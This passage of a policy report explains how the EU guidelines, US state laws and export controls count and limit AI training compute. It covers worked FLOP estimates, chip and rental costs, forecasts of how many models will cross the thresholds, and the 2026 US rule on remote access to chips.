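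The Commission and its advisers disagree most about models built from other models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model. Under the guidelines, the total is 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would make an exception to their usual rule for merged models and count only the largest component, 10²⁵, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule prevents this, but it could overstate the total if the ten models share a base, because the guidelines do not specify that the base counts only once.

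The EU guidelines do not count compute used in failed experiments, because these improve the final model only through what people learn from them. Neither the guidelines nor SB 53 has a rule for cases where a run goes wrong halfway and the developer resumes from an earlier saved copy.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both a model-based and a hardware-based figure. The regulator would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and ask questions if the two were far apart. An annex to the study names the harmonic mean instead, but the choice hardly matters, since both means of the two Llama figures above are about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of minor steps that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked for it.

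The Commission took up neither idea. The 20 per cent exemption would have been risky near the threshold, since a developer that tracked 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and left out 19 per cent of its total compute would already have passed 10²⁵. Two figures would have been more useful than one because each depends heavily on its inputs, and a large developer already keeps the records for both.

### A model below and above 10²⁵

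Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. An older in-house model with 200 billion parameters generated 1.5 trillion of those tokens. It generated 6 trillion in all, but the company rejected most of them and published none. After pre-training, the company fine-tunes the new model on 100 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on 1 trillion of them.

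| Step | Calculation | Updates only (10²⁴ FLOP) | Erben and colleagues (10²⁴ FLOP) | Cumulative, EU (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10¹³ | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Learning from attempts | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹² | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 6 × 10¹² | – | – | 2.40 |
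| **Total** | | **7.86** | **8.66** | **11.06** |

Only the cumulative total exceeds 10²⁵. It would still do so if the Commission decided not to count attempts, because the remaining steps add up to 1.03 × 10²⁵. However, if the company published its synthetic data, the total would fall to 8.7 × 10²⁴ and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply, even though the model would be the same.

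The European Commission expects developers to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. Here the total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ when pre-training ends. If the company decides on reinforcement learning only afterwards, it has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that the extra training will take the model past 10²⁵.

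The 30 per cent margin could hide a mistake in this case. If the company forgot the synthetic data, it would report 8.7 × 10²⁴, and the true total would still lie within 30 per cent of that. The Commission intends the margin to cover honest uncertainty, not missing items, but an official who looked only at the total could not tell the two apart.

### Modifying another company's model

Many firms adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model. A firm that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original poses systemic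 risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

The new provider's duties depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the documentation need only cover the modification and its data. If the original poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1-405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify Llama without becoming the modified model's provider, even though a new model trained with that much compute would be above the EU's threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider, but in its guidelines the Commission expects the number of modifiers who do to rise as firms use more compute for modifications.

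The rule also leaves a gap just below 10²⁵. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The combined total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the modification is only 22 per cent of the original, less than one third, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company does not have to count work that others do on their own account. On a literal reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. If the second company had added 3.1 × 10²⁴, it would have become the provider and had to include the original training, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission could still act in the first case if it found out, because it calls the one-third rule only indicative and can designate a model itself.

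Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have made it a new covered model. SB 53 has no such threshold for fine-tuning, and its compute total includes the original training run. Even light fine-tuning of an open model above 10²⁶ operations therefore produces another model above 10²⁶. SB 53 does not make clear whether the firm that did the fine-tuning has "trained" a frontier model.

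### What outsiders can estimate

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it by applying the same two methods to whatever is public, and the result can be very uncertain. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. If the run lasted two to four months at a utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, it used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold falls within that range, so the number of chips alone is not enough to determine whether GPT-4 passed it.

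The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of such estimates. When there is no published figure, it estimates compute from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and duration of the run. Epoch AI's *AI Models* labels each record by its uncertainty. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside them.

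These ranges are wide compared with the gap between the EU's threshold and the American one. A "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ covers anything from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. The whole range lies above 10²⁵ only if the central estimate exceeds 3 × 10²⁵ for a "Confident" record, 10²⁶ for a "Likely" one and 3 × 10²⁶ for a "Speculative" one. It is also unclear whether some models exceed the lower threshold of 10²³. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

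Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores as another clue, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. A regulator could look more closely at any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But an efficient or distilled model would also stand out, even if its developer had hidden nothing. The compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because an outsider rarely knows how many samples or attempts a developer discarded. For the invented model above, someone who knew the exact number of parameters and pre-training tokens would calculate 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two thirds of the cumulative total.

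## Estimating who can cross a threshold

The hardware formula for measuring a finished training run can also convert a threshold into a number of chips and a length of time, and a rental price then gives the cost. Figures on who has the chips give a rough idea of which developers could cross the threshold.

### From FLOP to chips and dollars

At 40 per cent of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, an H100 running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs

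(9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A developer therefore needs about 2,900 H100s to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and about 29,000 to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. Half as many chips would take 200 days. The number needed also depends just as much on utilisation, which usually ranges from 20 to 60 per cent. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 5,900 H100s at the low end of that range and about 2,000 at the high end.

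Newer chips reduce these numbers. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so about 1,300 of them would reach 10²⁵ in 100 days and 13,000 would reach 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit would halve both numbers if utilisation stayed the same. Epoch AI converts all AI chips to H100-equivalents using the ratio of their 8-bit speeds, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s.

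Large developers negotiate their own rental prices and seldom publish them, but two reported bills allow us to estimate a range. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI paid roughly $2 per hour for each. Prices then rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which raises the figure to about $2.60.

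The other bill is much higher. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. That comes to at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium to get so much capacity at once.

A developer buying the hardware instead would pay about $25,000 per H100, Epoch AI estimates, excluding servers, networking and buildings. Epoch AI reports that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 each with everything included.

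| For a 100-day run at 40% utilisation | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| TPUv7s | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| H100-hours | 7 million | 70 million |
| Rent at $2.60 per H100-hour | $18 million | $180 million |
| Rent at $5.70 per H100-hour | $40 million | $400 million |
| Buying the H100s alone | $73 million | $730 million |
| Building a complete site | $150 million | $1.5 billion |

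Renting TPUs would cost the same if cloud companies charged in proportion to speed, which would mean about $6 per TPUv7-hour for the lower price. In practice, a new generation of chips usually does more work per dollar.

The rental figures for 10²⁵ fit the European Commission's statement that such a run costs tens of millions of euros. A run just above 10²⁶ would have fallen below the $100 million cost test in New York's original law once the rental price dropped to about $1.40 per hour. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the price would fall from $2.60 to $1.40 in a little over two years. A shortage can interrupt this trend, as the price rise of 2026 shows.

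### The run and the rest of the budget

Renting the compute for a single training run accounts for a small part of a leading developer's spending. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and training therefore accounted for about $8 billion of its $16 billion compute spending. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $140 million, less than 2 per cent of that $8 billion. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other laboratories.

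Failed runs also raise the cost. Suppose a company is halfway through a $180 million run when it finds a fault, discards the work and starts again. It pays $270 million, before salaries, for a model whose compute total under the EU's guidelines is still 10²⁶, because discarded runs do not count.

A newcomer that follows published methods can skip many of the experiments, so OpenAI's budget greatly overstates the cost of crossing a threshold once. That budget is a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. Companies already at the frontier can cross the American threshold cheaply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At $2.60 per hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than two days of that spending.

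A company just under the $500 million revenue test in the American state laws would have to spend between a third and four fifths of its annual revenue on renting compute alone, so it would almost certainly need investors' money.

### Who has the chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated the world's AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. By May 2026, the institute had raised its estimate to about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

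The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, total sales would pass 50 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025.

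The largest sites have grown even faster. The December 2025 article gave about 300,000 H100-equivalents for New Carlisle, then one of the largest sites. Epoch AI's later data put it at 470,000 in that month and show Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 by the end of May 2026. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June, the institute expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists it as the world's largest AI data centre as of November. A developer that could keep all of Colossus 2 at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half hours and 10²⁶ in less than three days.

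This growth also pushes more sites past a fixed cluster threshold. In Epoch AI's data, Colossus 1 was the first site to reach the reporting level of Executive Order 14110, about 100,000 H100s, in September 2024. About 20 others had reached it by the end of May 2026. Some of these sites may contain several clusters, which the order would have measured separately.

Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. But owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google rents out much of its capacity and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much compute the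 five largest American developers use:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.5% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9% |
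| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.8% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more, but this doesn't affect who could cross the thresholds, since any of the five could have trained a model above 10²⁶ with less than a twentieth of its chips.

Together they used less than half of the world's running AI compute. Companies other than the five big owners held 29 per cent of the total, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 200 clusters of 29,000. Much of that hardware is in small or busy installations, so 200 is an upper limit. Still, the hardware for a training run of 10²⁶ operations was no longer rare by the end of 2025. A newcomer is limited by money and by whether a cloud company will rent it tens of thousands of connected chips for three months.

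Geography narrows the group further. About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. American export rules are one reason for the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent as many as Colossus 2, and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle. Yet at 40 per cent utilisation the site could perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set in 2023, in about five weeks, so a country that is far behind in hardware can still cross it.

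### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold. They first project the total compute available for AI by combining two growth rates. One analysis of chip production and spending gives 3.4-fold a year, while training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning weight the lower rate three times as heavily as the higher, which yields about 4.1-fold a year.

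They then assume that 40 per cent of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running models. They also assume that the largest model each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of the training share. In the historical data, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 46 per cent in 2020 and Google's Minerva took 15 per cent in 2022.

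Finally, Kumar and Manning divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP), used about 90 per cent of all training compute. The simulation adds models of random size to each size band until the band's compute is used up, then counts the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for growth, the largest model's share and the division among sizes.

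| Median forecast (90% range) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The table exaggerates the contrast between the first two rows, which are running totals, and the last row, which counts only one year's models. Some contrast remains in the annual counts. The medians imply 22 new models above 10²⁵ in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier stays at about 15 a year. Narrowing the relative threshold to within a factor of about three of the largest run gives a steady 6 to 8 models a year.

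Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to "predict" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. They also acknowledge that the weighting of the two growth rates is a matter of judgement.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumes that other models will be spread out below it much as they were in the past. It forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The agreement gives more support to the arithmetic than to the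 data, because both forecasts use the same database. That database includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or cost more than $1 million to train, and it misses any that a developer never announces.

The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number a law covers. Some models above 10²⁵ are available only in China, so EU law does not cover them, and it is unclear whether all video generators count as general-purpose. But firms that heavily modify a model can become providers, and neither forecast counts them. The American state laws also cover developers that use their models only internally.

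### The count so far

The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI and runs to mid-2025. It names 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and mentions another 22 that might be. This is in line with Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. But only nine of the 33 have what Epoch calls a high-precision estimate. For many of the others, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

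Two models on the list are above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI separately puts Grok 4, the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That makes at most three models above 10²⁶, or two if the estimate for Claude is too high. Both this count and Crowell & Moring's "only a handful" in 2026 are well below the 24 that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of the year.

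This does not refute the forecast. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, when the number above 10²⁶ FLOP should have started to climb. The leading developers had enough chips to train models that large. The true count for late 2026 is probably higher than the published one, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Why a fixed line reaches further each year

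The main reason is that the largest models use increasing amounts of training compute while the threshold stays fixed. When Gemini Ultra was the largest model, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covered models trained with at least a fifth as much compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the same threshold covers models trained with at least a fiftieth as much.

Kumar and Manning's assumptions make it possible to work out roughly how many models this adds. In their central case, each tenfold step down in size receives a tenth of the compute, but the models there also need only a tenth as much each. Every tenfold band therefore contains about the same number of new models, around 15 a year. If M is the compute of the largest run and T is the threshold,

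new models above T per year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(M/T)

If M grows 4.1-fold a year, the logarithm increases by about 0.6 a year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The median forecasts for 10²⁵ rise similarly, from 22 new models to 32, 40 and 48. With a relative threshold, T rises in proportion to M, so their ratio and the number of new models each year stay constant. The drawback is that a model can drop out of coverage because someone else has trained a larger one.

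As the threshold falls further behind the frontier, it also covers more companies that can afford a few thousand chips but not a few hundred thousand. Epoch AI's list of 33 models from 12 developers already includes some of these companies, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral, both with models just above 10²⁵.

Cheaper computation helps more developers cross a threshold, but slowly. If prices fell in line with the 30 per cent annual improvement in chips, it would take almost nine years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to become as cheap as one of 10²⁵ is now. Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training cluster has roughly tripled each year, and its forecast depends heavily on that trend continuing. In its conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers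 keep up with the frontier, there are 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 instead of 235.

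## Controlling access to chips and rented computing power

Export controls can prevent developers from certain countries from getting chips even if they have enough money, contrary to what forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold assume. The controls apply to hardware before any training takes place. They depend on who the buyer is, so a Chinese company needs the same licence whether it wants the chips for weather forecasting or for a frontier model.

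### How a chip comes under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. The decision depends on what the chip can do, which country it is going to, who will use it, and for what purpose.

BIS measures what a chip can do by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

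An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the choice of number format doesn't change its TPP, though it can halve a developer's reported FLOP. Since October 2023, exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China has required a licence, as has exporting some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The older A100, at 312 × 16 = 4,992, is just above the threshold.

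The first version of the measure was easier to get around. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes the October 2022 controls, which applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections, kept its calculating speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, which it released in December 2024.

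US export controls on chips would cover very little without "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US export law to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these rules to apply the controls to chips made in Taiwanese factories.

Later rules deal with China's attempts to make its own chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted customers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A Chinese company could also design a chip and order it from a foreign factory under another firm's name. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published in the Federal Register in January 2025, set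 out stricter customer checks for chip factories. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise.

### The AI Diffusion Framework and the reversal on China

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. It made exceptions for 18 allies, small quantities and approved data centres, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

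The Framework also brought a compute threshold into export law. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A buyer who has a model's weights doesn't need the chips that were used to train it. Open models were exempt, since anyone can already download them. Neither of the two models that Epoch AI lists above 10²⁶ had been released by January 2025, so this was a control on future models, like the same threshold in Executive Order 14110.

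The chip industry's American trade association, SIA (2025), objected to the hardware part, complaining that a worldwide licensing system with country quotas would cover mainstream products whatever their use or the size of the cluster. The association's members sell those products, but the complaint about cluster size has some force because the stated aim was to control only the frontier. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and removed the licence category for model weights.

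Meanwhile, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a chip as it ships to American users (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so for every million H200s shipped to American users, China could receive 500,000, enough for 17 clusters that can each perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to stop unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

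The newer Blackwell generation stayed off limits, and a memo of May 2026 reaffirmed the ban.

### Renting what one may not buy

Until November 2026 the controls applied to hardware but not to remote access. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy Blackwell servers for Shanghai, as did its subsidiary in Singapore, but the company could rent time on the same kind of server in a Malaysian data centre that someone else owned.

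*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS did not consider supplying cloud computing an export, because the customer received the results of a calculation and no controlled goods crossed a border. BIS took this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. For an AI developer, though, the result of the calculation is a trained model, and the developer can download its weights and run them anywhere.

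The total amount of computing power that Chinese companies have rented is not public, but individual cases have been reported. According to the *New York Times*, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the accusation and adds that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Buying the servers would have broken the rules, but it is less clear whether using the ones in Thailand did, given the 2009 opinion.

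### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located and covers indirect access, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary.

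The licence still applies to chips and not to the cloud service. So if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip moves. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States does not seem to need one, because the rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries.

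Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for a significant amount as 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips concerned. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold of 760 H100s is far below the 100,000 or so at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. Renting that many at $2.60 an hour would cost about $17 million a year, which many companies that will never train a frontier model could afford. BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and the low threshold makes more sense for that purpose, because 760 H100s can serve a large model to many users or fine-tune a smaller one.

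Splitting an order among sites does not necessarily avoid the limit, which applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate. Four unconnected sites with 750 H100s each would individually stay below the limit, but together they would have enough chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 100 days. If a developer found a way to train across them, that might make them "linked", but each operator would see only its own part of the job.

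Suppose a Malaysian company runs 10,000 H100s and already rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence, which BIS will decide on case by case. It could instead cut the developer back to 750 chips. If it does neither, it faces "future export restrictions", which would mainly affect its next order of chips. It must also find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls each of its other customers. These checks can also help governments detect large training runs.

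The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS considers these harmless, but they run on the same chips as language models. A company that rents 5,000 chips for its video feed could use them to train a language model at night, and the data centre's operator would have to detect the change in use.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be sent on elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption makes it easier for an American cloud provider than a Malaysian one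 to keep building data centres in Johor. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

The new rule also gives foreign chip factories less room for judgement, because they have fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption when the chip's designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

The rule is "interim final", so it is already in force, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main points of dispute. It also calls BIS's current position on the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable".

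### Early effects

Within a week of the rule's start, people at Chinese developers were predicting delays. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new restrictions could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

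These are expectations from people with an interest in how Washington sees the rule. Moonshot's expectation is also conditional, and existing rentals can continue until February while data centres apply for licences. The rule cannot explain why Z.AI missed its November date. One source attributes that partly to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at stopping others from distilling their models. Losing distillation and rented chips at about the same time hurts more than losing either alone, and it makes the effect of the chip rule hard to isolate.

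A rental price index for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, fell 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. This is what one would expect if large customers were leaving, though a fall of that size could have other causes. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres have been sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

### How well the controls work

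The controls have not kept advanced chips out of China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told senators in December that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into the country. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Estimates for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ranged from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand. Even the low figure matters for a compute threshold, because ten thousand H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. In practice, smugglers' customers are scattered, and smuggled chips are worth less than legal ones because they come without spare parts or the maker's support.

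China also makes its own chips, as Huawei's large but expensive data centre in Inner Mongolia shows, but its total computing power is still small. If a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips, the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. Less than 2 per cent of that would be enough for one run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so China can train a model above the American threshold despite the controls. The controls do limit how many such runs its developers can do, how many experiments they can do beforehand and how many users they can serve afterwards. Chips rented abroad add to the 2 million, so the November rule could matter more than its late arrival suggests.

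The models themselves point the same way, at least up to early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Both it and DeepSeek's V3 are below the EU's threshold. Google had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations for Gemini Ultra a year before V3 appeared, and xAI's Grok-3, released two months after V3, took about 140 times as much computing as V3. There is no comparable evidence for the Chinese models of 2026. Z.AI's model has 3 trillion parameters, but its training compute can't be worked out from that figure because the number of parameters active for each token and the amount of training data are unknown.

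None of this shows what Chinese developers would have done without the controls, and they might have spent less than their American rivals anyway. But the hardware gap is wide, and companies that pay extra for Huawei's machines, rent computing power in Johor and buy chips from smugglers are evidently short of chips.

### A wider gap or a stronger rival

Supporters expect the gap to grow. Each new generation of chips does more work per dollar, so a developer stuck with older chips falls further behind. The Business Times adds that the latest measures threaten Chinese companies' ability to build good models cheaply, which has kept them competitive through years of controls.

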